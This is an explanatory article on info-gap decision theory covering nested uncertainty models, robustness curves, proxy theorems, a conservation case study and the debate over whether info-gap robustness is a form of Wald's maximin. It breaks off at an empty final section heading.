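# The horizon of uncertainty in info-gap decision theory

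## How an info-gap model represents uncertainty around an estimate

Info-gap decision theory is a method for choosing between courses of action when the decision maker has an estimate of an important quantity but little idea how wrong it is. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed the theory, and people have applied it in fields including structural design, conservation biology and finance. Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* defines an "info-gap" as the disparity between what people know and what they need to know to decide reliably.

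*Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2017) illustrates such a gap with a factory that releases toxic waste into a river. The harm depends on how fast the river removes the waste, and that rate depends on temperature, concentration, the surfaces the water runs over and many other factors. An accurate model of the removal rate would be very expensive, so anyone deciding how much waste to allow has to use the best model available. That model is wrong to some degree, but nobody knows by how much, or how probable an error of any given size is.

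Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation (dice) or from past statistics (fire insurance). Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists, generally because the situation is too unlike any other. Ben-Haim usually says "severe uncertainty" and treats it as the same thing. "Deep uncertainty" comes from policy analysis and is broader. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities to assign to its variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. People who agree about every probability may therefore still face deep uncertainty if they disagree about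 what they want.

The theory grew out of engineering. Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?* traces it from the assay of materials, through mechanical systems, to the reliability of machines and structures. Reliability engineers traditionally judged a design by the probability that it would do its job. But many of the uncertainties in a mechanical system come from new materials or unfamiliar environments, where, according to Technion's *Mechanical Reliability*, a probability distribution can be hard to verify. In his 1996 book on the subject, Ben-Haim instead asked how wrong the data and models can be before the design fails. The same question applies beyond machines, and he extended it to decisions in general in *Information Gap Decision Theory* (2001), whose second edition appeared in 2006 as *Info-Gap Decision Theory*.

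### The family of sets

Write u for the true value of the uncertain quantity and ũ for the estimate. An info-gap model is a family of sets U(h), one for each number h from zero upwards. Each set contains all the values of u that lie within a distance h of the estimate, on some measure of distance that the analyst has chosen. The number h is the horizon of uncertainty. (Older papers write α and call it the uncertainty parameter.)

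The family has to obey two axioms:

- Contraction: U(0) contains the estimate and nothing else. At a horizon of zero there is no error.
- Nesting: if h is smaller than h′, then every value in U(h) is also in U(h′). A wider horizon can add possibilities but never removes any.

The simplest example is the fractional-error model, in which h is the largest error allowed as a fraction of the estimate:

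U(h) = { u : |u − ũ| / ũ ≤ h }, for h ≥ 0

If the estimate is 100, the set at h = 0 contains only 100. At h = 0.2 it is the interval from 80 to 120, and at h = 0.5 it is the interval from 50 to 150. Each set contains the previous one, as nesting requires.

A horizon of 0.2 means "up to 20 percent out" here because this model measures error as a fraction. In other models, h can have units. Ben-Haim (1999), in *Set-Models of Information-Gap Uncertainty*, describes a thin cylindrical shell whose radius may differ from the design by up to h at any point, so h is a length. Readers therefore need to know the model to interpret a horizon of 0.2.

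The choice of measure matters more when several quantities are uncertain together, because a single h sets the ranges for all of them. Modellers usually divide each error by a scale s for that quantity. Suppose a project has an estimated cost of 100 with a scale of 10, and an estimated demand of 50 with a scale of 20. At h = 1, the cost runs from 90 to 110 and the demand from 30 to 70. At h = 2, the ranges are 80 to 120 and 10 to 90. The model therefore treats an error of 20 in demand as being as large as an error of 10 in cost. The axioms don't determine this equivalence, so the modeller has to choose it. Ben-Haim advises choosing the smallest or strictest family of sets consistent with the prior information, which is sensible but leaves much to judgement when information is very poor.

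The 1999 paper had four axioms. The extra two required the sets to keep their size and shape when the estimate moves (translation) and to grow in proportion to h (linear expansion). Two years later, *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2001) treated nesting as the basic axiom and the rest as structural properties that many applications have. Translation cannot be a general requirement because the fractional-error model does not satisfy it. At h = 0.2, that model's interval is 40 wide around an estimate of 100 and 80 wide around an estimate of 200.

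The core of the definition is uncontroversial. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011), which compares three methods for deciding under severe uncertainty, uses the same nested family and also calls h the horizon of uncertainty. Even Moshe Sniedovich, the theory's most persistent critic, states contraction and nesting in the same form in *Review 2-2022* (2022).

### When the unknown is a function

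The uncertain quantity is often a whole curve, such as the force of an earthquake over time or the rate of waste removal along a river. The estimate ũ(t) is then also a curve, and each U(h) is a set of curves.

In an envelope-bound model the analyst knows roughly where the estimate is likely to go wrong, and expresses this as a function ψ(t):

U(h) = { u(t) : |u(t) − ũ(t)| ≤ h ψ(t) }, for h ≥ 0

The model places a band around the estimated curve, with the function ψ setting the band's shape and h its width. If ψ is 1 between two dates and 0 otherwise, the model allows for errors only between those dates. If ψ is the size of the estimate itself, the result is the fractional-error model applied at every moment.

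For earthquakes and other brief, violent disturbances Ben-Haim uses an energy-bound model. It adds up the squared deviation over the whole event:

U(h) = { u(t) : ∫ [u(t) − ũ(t)]² dt ≤ h² }, for h ≥ 0

Suppose one earthquake exceeds the expected force by 2 units for one second, and another exceeds it by 20 units for a hundredth of a second. The integral of the squared deviation is 4 for both (2² × 1 and 20² × 0.01), so both enter the family at h = 2 in the energy-bound model. In an envelope-bound model with ψ = 1 throughout, the first still enters at h = 2, but the second enters only at h = 20. The estimate is the same in both models, but they differ in which errors count as close to it. An engineer worried about sudden shocks would have to think hard about which model fits the evidence.

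### Two levels of uncertainty

With the earlier estimate of 100 and a horizon of 0.2, the decision maker does not know which value between 80 and 120 is the true one. They also do not know whether 0.2 is the right horizon, since the true value might be 130 or even 400. Ben-Haim counts these as two separate levels of uncertainty, the unknown value within U(h) and the unknown size of h.

An info-gap model differs from an ordinary statement of tolerances because the size of h is unknown. A manufacturer who can promise that a part is within 20 percent of its nominal weight gives the buyer a single set of possible weights, and the buyer can plan for all of them. An info-gap model is instead the entire family of sets, and the analysis does not rest on any estimate of the true horizon (Ben-Haim, 2010).

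Since nobody can say where h should stop, the family usually has no largest set, but physics or the meaning of the quantity can impose limits. A mass cannot be negative, so if the estimate of 100 is a mass, the lower end of the interval reaches zero at h = 1 and stays there while the upper end keeps rising (at h = 3 the set runs from 0 to 400). A probability has limits on both sides. If the estimate is 0.7 and the model allows an error of up to h either way, the set runs from 0.5 to 0.9 at h = 0.2, and from 0.3 to 1 at h = 0.4, since a probability cannot exceed 1. From h = 0.7 onwards it covers everything from 0 to 1, which is the largest possible set. Technion's introduction points out that a limit of this kind follows from the mathematical definition of probability and reflects no knowledge of the event.

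Because h has no upper limit, Ben-Haim concludes that an info-gap model has no known worst case. In the earthquake example, an engineer cannot find the most damaging ground motion and build for it, because for any motion the engineer picks, some larger h admits a worse one. In the 1999 paper, Ben-Haim therefore rules out a worst-case analysis for this problem.

The family of sets as a whole has no worst case, provided it is unbounded. For a probability, the sets stop growing, and the worst value is 0 or 1, whichever is more harmful. Each single set also generally has a worst member. For example, if high values are bad, the worst value at h = 0.2 is 120. The theory relies on these worst members because a decision's robustness is the largest horizon at which it still meets the requirement under the worst value in U(h). This is why Sniedovich maintains that the method is a worst-case analysis.

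### Why the model is not a uniform distribution

The interval from 80 to 120 has no probabilities attached, but readers used to probability tend to assume that every value in it is equally likely. This assumption follows the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them.

Ben-Haim denies that an info-gap model assigns equal probability to every value in the interval, and he is right that equal probabilities are a substantial claim. A uniform distribution from 80 to 120 implies a 25% chance that the true value is above 110 and a 50% chance that it is between 90 and 110. An info-gap model implies neither, and is compatible with the true value almost certainly being close to 81. Ben-Haim argues that the model is less informative than any one of the infinitely many probability distributions that fit it, including the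 uniform distribution.

John Maynard Keynes criticised the principle of indifference using an example from Johannes von Kries, which shows what goes wrong when people turn ignorance into equal odds. In Ben-Haim's version, all anyone knows about a substance is that its specific gravity, its mass in grams per cubic centimetre, is between 1 and 3. The principle spreads the probability evenly over that range. The interval from 3/2 to 3 covers three quarters of the range, so the probability that the specific gravity lies there is 3/4.

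We can also describe the same substance by its specific volume, the volume per unit of mass. This is one divided by the specific gravity, so it must lie between 1/3 and 1. Indifference again spreads the probability evenly, so a specific volume between 1/3 and 2/3, which is half of the range, has probability 1/2. But this is the same event as a specific gravity between 3/2 and 3, which had probability 3/4. The probability changed only because we described the substance by a different quantity.

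Sets without probabilities avoid this contradiction. Saying that the specific gravity is between 1 and 3 is the same as saying that the specific volume is between 1/3 and 1, and neither statement requires distributing probability within the range. A milder version of the problem remains, because the set of possibilities at a given horizon h depends on which quantity the analyst estimates. In the fractional-error model, an estimate of 2 for the specific gravity and h = 0.5 give a range from 1 to 3. An analyst who starts from the specific volume has an estimate of 1/2, and h = 0.5 then gives a range from 1/4 to 3/4, which corresponds to a specific gravity between 4/3 and 4. The two analysts don't contradict each other, because they have built different models.

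Ben-Haim proved in 1999 that, for a wide class of models, no rescaling of h can turn it into a probability. Some people have suspected that h is one, because the sets grow with h much as the probability of an interval grows with its width. The idea of the proof is that if the probability of a set depended on h alone, all sets with the same h would have the same probability. When error is measured in absolute units and h = 20, for example, the sets around the estimates 100, 200, 300 and so on are the intervals 80 to 120, 180 to 220, 280 to 320 and so on, none of which overlap. There are infinitely many of these intervals and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so each must have probability zero. The same goes for every other value of h, so every interval on the line would have probability zero, however wide. That is impossible, because the probabilities must add up to 1 over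 the whole line.

The result rules out only a single probability distribution that treats every possible estimate alike. One can still draw a bell curve around a particular estimate, say 100, and read off a probability for each U(h), and Ben-Haim grants that probabilities can be defined on these sets. But under severe uncertainty, the decision maker has no evidence for that bell curve over some other curve. A value that enters the family only at a large h is far from the estimate, but the model gives no grounds for calling it improbable. Sniedovich fully agrees on this point, and describes the model as lacking any measure of the likelihood, plausibility or chance that the true value lies in one place and not another.

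## Robustness as the largest horizon at which a requirement is met

An info-gap model contains no probabilities, so an analyst cannot use it to calculate how likely an option is to succeed. The analyst can still calculate how wrong the estimate would have to be before the option could fail. Let R(d, u) be the outcome of decision d when the uncertain quantity turns out to be u, and let Rc be the requirement, the least outcome the decision maker will accept. The robustness of d is

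ĥ(d) = max{ h ≥ 0 : R(d, u) ≥ Rc for every u in U(h) }

This is the largest horizon of uncertainty at which every value in the set still gives an acceptable outcome.

To compute an option's robustness, an analyst finds the worst outcome in U(h) for a fixed h, then raises h until the worst outcome has fallen to Rc. The robustness is that value of h. Because the sets are nested, the worst outcome can only fall or stay level as h grows. If an option misses the requirement even when the estimate is exactly right, its robustness is zero by convention.

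Take two options that depend on the same quantity u, which can be any real number. The estimate is 100 and errors are fractional, so U(h) runs from 100 − 100h to 100 + 100h. Option A pays 2u and option B pays 100 + u/2. Both pay least when u is lowest, so their worst outcomes are:

- Option A: 2 × (100 − 100h) = 200 − 200h
- Option B: 100 + (100 − 100h)/2 = 150 − 50h

Suppose the decision maker needs at least 140. A's worst outcome falls to 140 at h = 0.30, and B's at h = 0.20. A is therefore safe against any error of up to 30 percent in the estimate, and B against any error of up to 20 percent. The same algebra works for other requirements:

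ĥ(A) = (200 − Rc)/200 for Rc up to 200

ĥ(B) = (150 − Rc)/50 for Rc up to 150

In both formulas, the numerator is the margin between the predicted outcome and the requirement, and the denominator is how fast the worst outcome falls as h grows. An option can therefore be robust because it has a large margin or because errors in the estimate hardly affect its outcome.

When the outcome is a loss or a strain, the analyst finds the largest value in each set and compares it with the maximum allowed. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, does this for a beam supported at each end. The estimated load is uniform along the beam, but the true load at any point may differ from it by up to h. The beam fails if its bending moment, the turning force that bends it, exceeds a critical value Mc. In the worst case, the load exceeds the estimate by h everywhere, which produces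 a moment of (φ̃ + h)L²/8 at the middle, where φ̃ is the estimated load per metre and L is the length. Setting this equal to Mc gives the robustness, ĥ = 8Mc/L² − φ̃. For a beam 4 metres long with an estimated load of 1,000 newtons per metre and a critical moment of 4,000 newton-metres, the robustness is 1,000 newtons per metre, so the beam could carry double the estimated load along its whole length without failing.

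### Reading a robustness curve

A robustness curve plots an option's robustness against the requirement. These are some points on the curves for A and B:

| Requirement | Robustness of A | Robustness of B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 140 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 133.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 120 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Robustness never rises as the requirement gets stricter. A decision maker with some freedom over the requirement can use the slope of each robustness curve to see how much robustness they would gain by relaxing it. Lowering the required payoff from 140 to 120, for example, adds 0.10 to A's robustness and 0.40 to B's.

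Each curve reaches zero at the option's own predicted outcome. A's predicted payoff is 200, and a decision maker who needs the full 200 has no protection, because even a slight overestimate of u would leave them short. *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load* (Ben-Haim, 2024) gives this as a reason for not choosing between designs on their predicted performance. Zero robustness at the prediction is not enough to support that conclusion, because it applies to B at 150 just as it does to A at 200, and someone who picks A for its higher prediction may only need 140, where A is more robust. The rule that robustness is zero at the predicted outcome also assumes that outcomes keep getting worse as h grows, so it doesn't hold for a guaranteed payment of 130, which has unlimited robustness at a requirement of 130.

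The better argument against relying on predictions is that the robustness curves can cross. At a requirement of 133.3, A and B both tolerate an error of one third. A is more robust above that requirement and B is more robust below it. Technion's *Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (2020) gives the condition for such a crossing when each option has a predicted value and an error scale, which is that one option has the higher prediction but the lower ratio of prediction to scale. A has the higher prediction (200 against 150) but the lower ratio (200/200 = 1 against 150/50 = 3), so their curves cross.

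Choosing the option with the best prediction always selects A. Robust satisficing selects A when the requirement is 140 and B when it is 120. ("Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for seeking an outcome that is good enough.) In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim applies this to choices between a new technology that looks better and an established, better-understood one. Users should keep the established technology if it reliably does what they need, and otherwise have reason to switch.

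Robustness depends heavily on the requirement, and it isn't always obvious what the requirement should be. Sometimes a regulator sets it, for example by limiting how often a plant may fail. Other times people start out wanting as much as possible. Ben-Haim gives the example of a firm's owner who wants the firm to last as long as it can but, on reflection, would be quite satisfied with confidence that it will last another 40 years. People also often don't know what to require, and then the whole curve of robustness against the requirement is more useful than any single point on it.

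Opportuneness measures the potential benefit of uncertainty. It is the smallest horizon at which some value in U(h) would produce a windfall of a chosen size. A payoff of 220 becomes possible at h = 0.10 for A but only at h = 1.40 for B, so A is more opportune.

### How the choice of scale affects the ranking

A and B depend on the same uncertain quantity. If the analyst let errors in that quantity grow twice as fast with h, both robustness values would halve and their order would stay the same. Comparisons between options that depend on different quantities are less reliable.

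Suppose a city is choosing between a dam and a desalination plant. The dam meets the city's requirement unless the estimate of river flow is off by more than 30 percent. The plant meets it unless the estimate of energy prices is off by more than 40 percent. If h limits both errors equally, so that h = 0.1 allows an error of up to 10 percent in each estimate, the robustness is 0.30 for the dam and 0.40 for the plant, so the plant looks better.

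Suppose the analyst thinks energy prices are harder to estimate than river flow, and lets the price errors grow twice as fast. At a horizon of h, energy prices may then be wrong by up to 2h, so the plant reaches its 40 percent limit at h = 0.20. The dam's robustness is still 0.30, so the dam now looks better, although both projects tolerate the same errors as before. Any factor above 4/3 reverses the order.

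The ranking therefore depends on the modeller's choice of scales, and data sometimes support that choice. In Technion's formula, an option's robustness is the margin divided by its estimated error, and past records may give a reasonable figure for that error. Under severe uncertainty, the figure may be little more than a guess, and a ranking based on it deserves no more confidence than the guess. It would be sensible to report how far the relative scales could change before the ranking reversed.

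### The Sumatran rhino

An example from conservation shows both a reversal of preference and the effect of scaling. In 1987 Maguire and colleagues used a decision tree to compare ways of saving the Sumatran rhino, and captive breeding had the highest expected utility. Conservationists tried it, but it did not increase the population, and capturing wild rhinos substantially harmed at least some of the groups they came from. Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005) reanalyzed a simplified version of the problem with info-gap theory in *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management*.

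They compared captive breeding, a new reserve and translocation, which means moving animals to another site. They considered four possible causes of decline and gave each a probability. For each option and cause, they also estimated the probability that the population would survive for 30 years, and used it as the utility:

| Cause of decline | Probability of cause | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
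|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Expected utility | | 0.095 | 0.14 | 0.195 |

Regan and colleagues chose these numbers subjectively, for illustration. They also assumed that only one cause operates at a time, although they thought all four probably affect the rhino at once. The example therefore demonstrates the method but is not much of a guide to saving rhinos.

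Regan and colleagues applied the fractional-error model, with a single h, to every probability and utility in the table. They kept each number between 0 and 1 and made the four probabilities of the causes add up to 1. The requirement was a minimum expected utility, and they looked at three levels:

- At 0.28, no option was acceptable, since even the best prediction is only 0.195.
- At 0.12, they preferred captive breeding, but noted that its robustness was rather low.
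- At 0.07, they preferred the new reserve, with a robustness of about 0.34.

They reported that the new reserve overtook captive breeding at a horizon of about 0.15, and that captive breeding became the worst of the three options beyond 0.4.

Captive breeding is fragile because nearly half of its expected utility comes from poaching, a cause with a probability of only 0.1. Against demographic accidents, which are chance runs of deaths or failed births in a small population, it is almost useless, and this is the most probable cause. The worst case therefore reduces every utility by the fraction h and shifts as much probability as possible towards demographic accidents. The guaranteed expected utilities are then:

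- Captive breeding: (1 − h)(0.195 − 0.185h)
- New reserve: (1 − h)(0.14 − 0.05h)

These expressions follow from the table and formulas that Regan and colleagues published, but they don't reproduce the crossing at 0.15. They are equal at h ≈ 0.41, where both options guarantee about 0.07. At a requirement of 0.07, the new reserve has a robustness of 0.413 and captive breeding 0.411. At 0.12, captive breeding is more robust, by 0.22 to 0.11. The preference does reverse, but only for requirements below about 0.07, so the published case for the new reserve seems overstated.

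Using a common fractional error is also a choice to scale each utility's uncertainty to its estimated value. At h = 0.5, the utility of 0.90 for captive breeding against poaching can fall to 0.45, but the utility of 0.01 against demographic accidents can move only between 0.005 and 0.015. The smallest guesses in the table therefore get the narrowest ranges, and it isn't clear why they should.

### When greater robustness means a greater chance of success

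Decision makers usually want to know which option is most likely to work. In some problems, robustness ranks the options in the same order as their probabilities of success, although it is not itself a probability. Ben-Haim calls the results that establish this "proxy theorems", because robustness serves as a proxy for a probability that nobody can calculate.

At a requirement of 120, for example, option A succeeds if u is at least 60 and option B succeeds if u is at least 40. Every value of u that makes A succeed also makes B succeed, so B is at least as likely to succeed as A whatever the true probability distribution of u. B is also more robust (0.60 against 0.40). At a requirement of 140, the thresholds are 70 for A and 80 for B, so A is both more robust and at least as likely to succeed. In each case, the options are equally likely to succeed only if u has zero probability of falling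 between the two thresholds.

The argument fails when neither option's set of successful values contains the other's. Suppose the estimate is again 100. The first option succeeds if u is between 60 and 140, so its robustness is 0.40. The second succeeds if u is at least 70, so its robustness is 0.30. If u is very likely to be near 200, the second option is very likely to succeed and the first is very likely to fail, even though the first is more robust.

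Ben-Haim (2014), in *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the two rankings to agree, together with two special cases. Ben-Haim (2011), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, sets them out in full. The main theorem starts from these assumptions:

- The outcome depends on a single uncertain number, and for each decision it moves in only one direction as that number rises.
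- The sets U(h) are nested, and the end of the set that contains the worst value moves without jumps as h grows.
- Both decisions have positive, finite robustness at the requirement.

Given these assumptions, the rankings agree if and only if the info-gap model and the true probability distribution are "coherent". Each decision starts to fail at some threshold value of the uncertain number. Coherence means, roughly, that the decision with the greater probability of staying on the safe side of its threshold also has more room between that threshold and the worst value in U(h). The theorem requires this at the horizons where each of the two decisions reaches its limit.

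In the first special case, which includes A and B, coherence is automatic because neither the info-gap model nor the probability distribution depends on which decision is made. Ben-Haim also applies this case to an animal with one hour left to feed. Its present site yields 1 unit of energy per hour for certain, while another site has an estimated yield of 1.1 with an error scale of 0.1. If the animal needs 0.9 units to survive the night, staying for 0.4 of the hour has a robustness of 2.67, and staying for 0.1 has a robustness of 2.11. If it needs 1.05 units, the figures are 0.17 and 0.44, so it should move sooner. In each case the more robust choice is also more likely to provide the energy the animal needs. Ben-Haim suggests that competition could favour animals that behave this way, though he notes that real foraging is much more complicated.

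The second special case covers options with different distributions. It requires rescaling the uncertain number so that it has the same distribution for every decision, and building the info-gap model on the rescaled number. For example, if each option's payoff follows a bell curve, one can subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Robustness is then the number of standard deviations between the mean and the requirement, and a robustness of 1 corresponds to an 84 percent chance of success. The analyst doesn't need to know the shape of the distribution. The estimates may be wrong, but every option's estimate has to be wrong in the same direction and by the same multiple of its error scale, which is a strong assumption when the estimates are poor.

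With an unsuitable info-gap model, the more robust option can be the one less likely to succeed. In one of Ben-Haim's examples, raising a design setting from 1 to 2 concentrates the true distribution of a loss closer to zero but widens the sets in the info-gap model. If the loss must not exceed 1, the change lowers the robustness from 1 to 0.5 but raises the probability of success from 63 to 86 percent.

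The requirement that the outcome move in one direction also excludes some natural problems, such as forecasts that must be neither too high nor too low. Technion's lecture notes omit the requirement and apply a proxy theorem to these forecasts. Two such forecasts may succeed over intervals where neither contains the other, so the theorem does not hold for them without further assumptions. Ben-Haim's fuller treatment uses forecasts for which only errors in one direction matter, such as a forecast of the time needed to reach an airport.

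Ben-Haim argues that the restriction to a single uncertain number is less limiting than it seems, because an analyst can combine many uncertain quantities into one. For example, an investor who is unsure about the returns on ten assets can treat the portfolio's total payoff as the uncertain number. But the distribution of that total depends on which assets the investor buys, so the first special case no longer applies and the analyst needs another reason to expect coherence. The same difficulty arises in the rhino problem because each option has its own set of uncertain utilities. The new reserve's greater robustness at a low requirement therefore does not by itself show that it is more likely to meet that requirement.

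Even when a proxy theorem applies, it only ranks the options by their probability of success. Ben-Haim points out that the highest available probability may still be very small. It is also unclear how anyone could check for coherence without knowing the distribution. Ben-Haim's answer is that competition favours coherent info-gap models, because agents who happen to have them survive more often, so the models spread over time. This may help explain the habits of animals or firms that repeatedly face similar choices, but it is much less help to someone making a single decision about an unfamiliar problem.

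## Whether info-gap robustness is a case of maximin

Because robustness depends on the worst value in each set U(h), it resembles the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, a much older rule for deciding without probabilities. Ben-Haim denied as early as 1999 that the two are the same. Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, published a proof in December 2006 that info-gap robustness is a special case of maximin and has restated it many times since.

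### Wald's rule

Maximin ranks each option by its worst possible outcome and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. In symbols, the decision maker solves

max over d of min over u in S(d) of f(d, u)

where S(d) is the set of values that u might take if the decision is d, and f(d, u) is the payoff. If u must lie between 50 and 150, for example, option A from the previous section pays at least 100 and option B at least 125, so maximin picks B.

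Wald adapted the rule from John von Neumann's game theory by treating uncertainty as a player called Nature. The decision maker moves first, and Nature then picks the value of u that does the most harm. Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, explains that this approach is appealing because a consistent enemy is predictable, which removes the uncertainty from the calculation. The resulting decisions, however, can be very cautious.

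In the maximin rule, the payoff f can be any function of the decision and the uncertain value, and the set of values open to Nature can depend on the decision. Sniedovich's theorem uses both of these features.

### Sniedovich's theorem

The usual info-gap calculation fixes an option d and looks for the largest safe horizon. Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* turns this into a game against Nature:

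1. The decision maker chooses a pair (d, h), meaning an option together with a horizon.
2. Nature chooses any value of u in U(h).
3. The payoff is h if the outcome R(d, u) meets the requirement, and 0 if it does not.

The worst payoff for a pair is h if every value in U(h) meets the requirement. If even one value fails, Nature picks it and the worst payoff is 0. A decision maker who maximizes the worst payoff therefore chooses the largest h for which every value in U(h) meets the requirement, and that h is the robustness.

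With a requirement of 140, options A and B give these figures:

| Horizon h | Worst outcome of A | Worst payoff of (A, h) | Worst outcome of B | Worst payoff of (B, h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 180 | 0.10 | 145 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 160 | 0.20 | 140 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 140 | 0.30 | 135 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 120 | 0 | 130 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 0 | 125 | 0 |

The highest worst-case payoff is 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B, which are their robustness values. Over all pairs, maximin picks (A, 0.30), so it makes the same choice as robust satisficing.

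The 2011 paper uses a penalty of minus infinity instead of 0. The difference matters only for an option that fails to meet the requirement even when the estimate is right. A penalty of 0 gives such an option a robustness of zero, as the info-gap convention does, while minus infinity marks it as infeasible.

The theorem also refutes Ben-Haim's 1999 argument that an unbounded family of sets has no worst case. A's worst outcome falls without limit as h grows, from 120 to 100 and lower, but A's payoff is 0 once it misses the requirement, and a larger horizon cannot lower that payoff further.

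The proof is correct and doesn't use the nesting of the sets. In the 2011 paper, Sniedovich proves the same result for any problem of maximizing a quantity subject to a constraint that must hold for every value of an uncertain parameter. This generality makes the theorem somewhat weaker as a criticism, because we learn little about a method from the fact that it fits the maximin form. Even an ordinary maximization with no uncertainty fits the form if we let Nature choose from a set with a single member.

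### The radius of stability

Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, claims more specifically that info-gap robustness is equivalent to the radius of stability. The radius of stability goes back to work on numerical methods by Wilf in 1960 and by Milne and Reynolds in 1962, who used the term for the radius of the largest circle, centred at the origin, inside which a formula remains stable. Engineers and mathematicians later applied the idea to many other systems. They divide a parameter's possible values into stable and unstable ones, take a nominal value, and find the largest ball around it that contains only stable values.

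A value of u is "stable" if the outcome meets the requirement. With a requirement of 140, A's stable values are those from 70 upwards. The largest interval of stable values around the estimate of 100 runs from 70 to 130. A's info-gap robustness is the radius of this interval, which is 30, or 0.30 as a fraction of the estimate.

The match is exact whenever the sets U(h) are balls under some measure of distance, as in most of the standard models. The info-gap axioms also allow lopsided sets that grow faster in one direction than another, so Ben-Haim's definition is slightly more general unless we count those sets as balls too. The idea is the same, and it was about forty years old when the first info-gap book came out. People had mostly used it to study small disturbances of a nominal value, which is one source of the criticism that info-gap analysis is local.

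Some optimization literature uses "stability radius" in another sense. In *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021), it is how far a parameter can move before a given solution stops being optimal or nearly optimal. The same paper uses "resilience radius" for the radius of the largest ball around a scenario throughout which some decision remains feasible. Robust satisficing is closer to the resilience radius, because it seeks the decision with the largest safe ball and doesn't require that decision to be optimal.

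### Ben-Haim's reply

Ben-Haim answers that maximin and robust satisficing are different strategies because they can recommend different actions. A decision maker has to know or estimate the horizon of uncertainty to use maximin, but has to know what outcome they require to use robust satisficing.

The bottom row of the table illustrates this. Suppose the decision maker believes the estimate could be wrong by up to 50 percent. Maximin selects B, which guarantees 125 against A's 100. If the decision maker needs 140, robust satisficing selects A, whose robustness is 0.30 against B's 0.20. Neither option guarantees 140 at a horizon of 0.50, but Ben-Haim would still choose A because it delivers 140 over a wider range of errors.

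This is good advice for someone who needs 140. A guarantee of 125 is no use to them, and A reaches 140 at every value of u where B does. The advice is worse for someone who would merely prefer to have 140. If u is 50, A yields 100 and B yields 125. Robust satisficing ignores this difference because both amounts miss the requirement, whereas ordinary maximin takes account of how bad a failure would be.

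The two strategies sometimes lead to the same choice. The robustness curves of A and B cross at a horizon of one third, so maximin picks A if the known horizon is smaller than that and B if it is larger. With a known horizon of 0.50 and a requirement of 120, both strategies pick B, though for different reasons.

Ben-Haim also argued in 2008 that maximin depends on the worst case, which people tend to know least about. Someone who is unsure which events are typical will usually be even less sure how extreme events can get, and a strategy built around a supposed worst case may guard against the wrong thing. Sniedovich objects that nobody has to know the worst case in advance, because solving the model identifies it. In his example, one player chooses x to make x² − y² small while an opponent chooses y to make it large. The opponent can pick any real number, but the best choice is always y =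 0, so the first player chooses x = 0.

The example shows that a set of possibilities can be unbounded and still contain a worst case. But the outcomes of A and B fall without limit as u falls, so if u could be any real number, neither option would have a worst outcome and ordinary maximin could not rank them. Ben-Haim is right that maximin must be given a horizon in such problems.

### How both can be right

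Sniedovich replies that the example of differing choices uses the wrong instance of maximin. He compares Ben-Haim's argument to claiming that linear equations are not a special case of quadratic ones because 2x − 1 = 0 and 2x − 1 − x² = 0 have different solutions. Getting the linear equation from the general quadratic requires setting the coefficient of x² to zero, and getting robust satisficing from maximin likewise requires using the payoff in the theorem.

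This is a fair answer to the claim that info-gap robustness is not a maximin model. But Ben-Haim's example is also correct, because he and Sniedovich apply maximin to different columns of the table. Sniedovich applies it to the payoffs of the pairs (d, h), where (A, 0.30) has the best worst payoff. Ben-Haim applies it to the original outcomes in the row for h = 0.50, where B has the best worst outcome. The theorem shows that robust satisficing has the mathematical form of maximin, but not that a person who ranks options by their worst outcomes at a known horizon will choose as a robust satisficer does.

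The constructed payoff is also an odd thing to want for its own sake. If u turns out to be 130, the owner of option A receives 260, not 0.30. The 0.30 measures how far a guarantee extends, and it is valuable only because the owner cares about reaching 140. In a 2012 discussion of satisficing and ordinary optimizing, Ben-Haim wrote that both may optimize something but differ in what the agent expects of the outcome. That seems the right way to describe the difference here too, though this means the difference is not mathematical.

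Ben-Haim even accepts that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer as following maximin, by supposing that the satisficer believes the horizon equals the robustness of the winning option. At A's robustness, h = 0.30, A guarantees 140 and B 135, so maximin picks A. But Ben-Haim points out that decision makers can't adopt whatever belief gives an acceptable answer. If the evidence suggests that the estimate may be off by 50 percent, they can't use 30 percent just because A is safe up to that point.

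Sniedovich calls this horizon a "magic value" because nobody knows it in advance, and notes that solving his version of the model yields it. An analyst can also find it by trial, solving an ordinary maximin problem at one horizon after another and keeping the largest horizon at which the best guaranteed outcome meets the requirement. For A and B, the best guaranteed outcome is 160 at h = 0.20, 140 at h = 0.30 and 130 at h = 0.40, so with a requirement of 140 the analyst stops at 0.30. Ben-Haim agrees that algorithms for one method can often solve problems posed in the other.

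### When the two methods choose the same option

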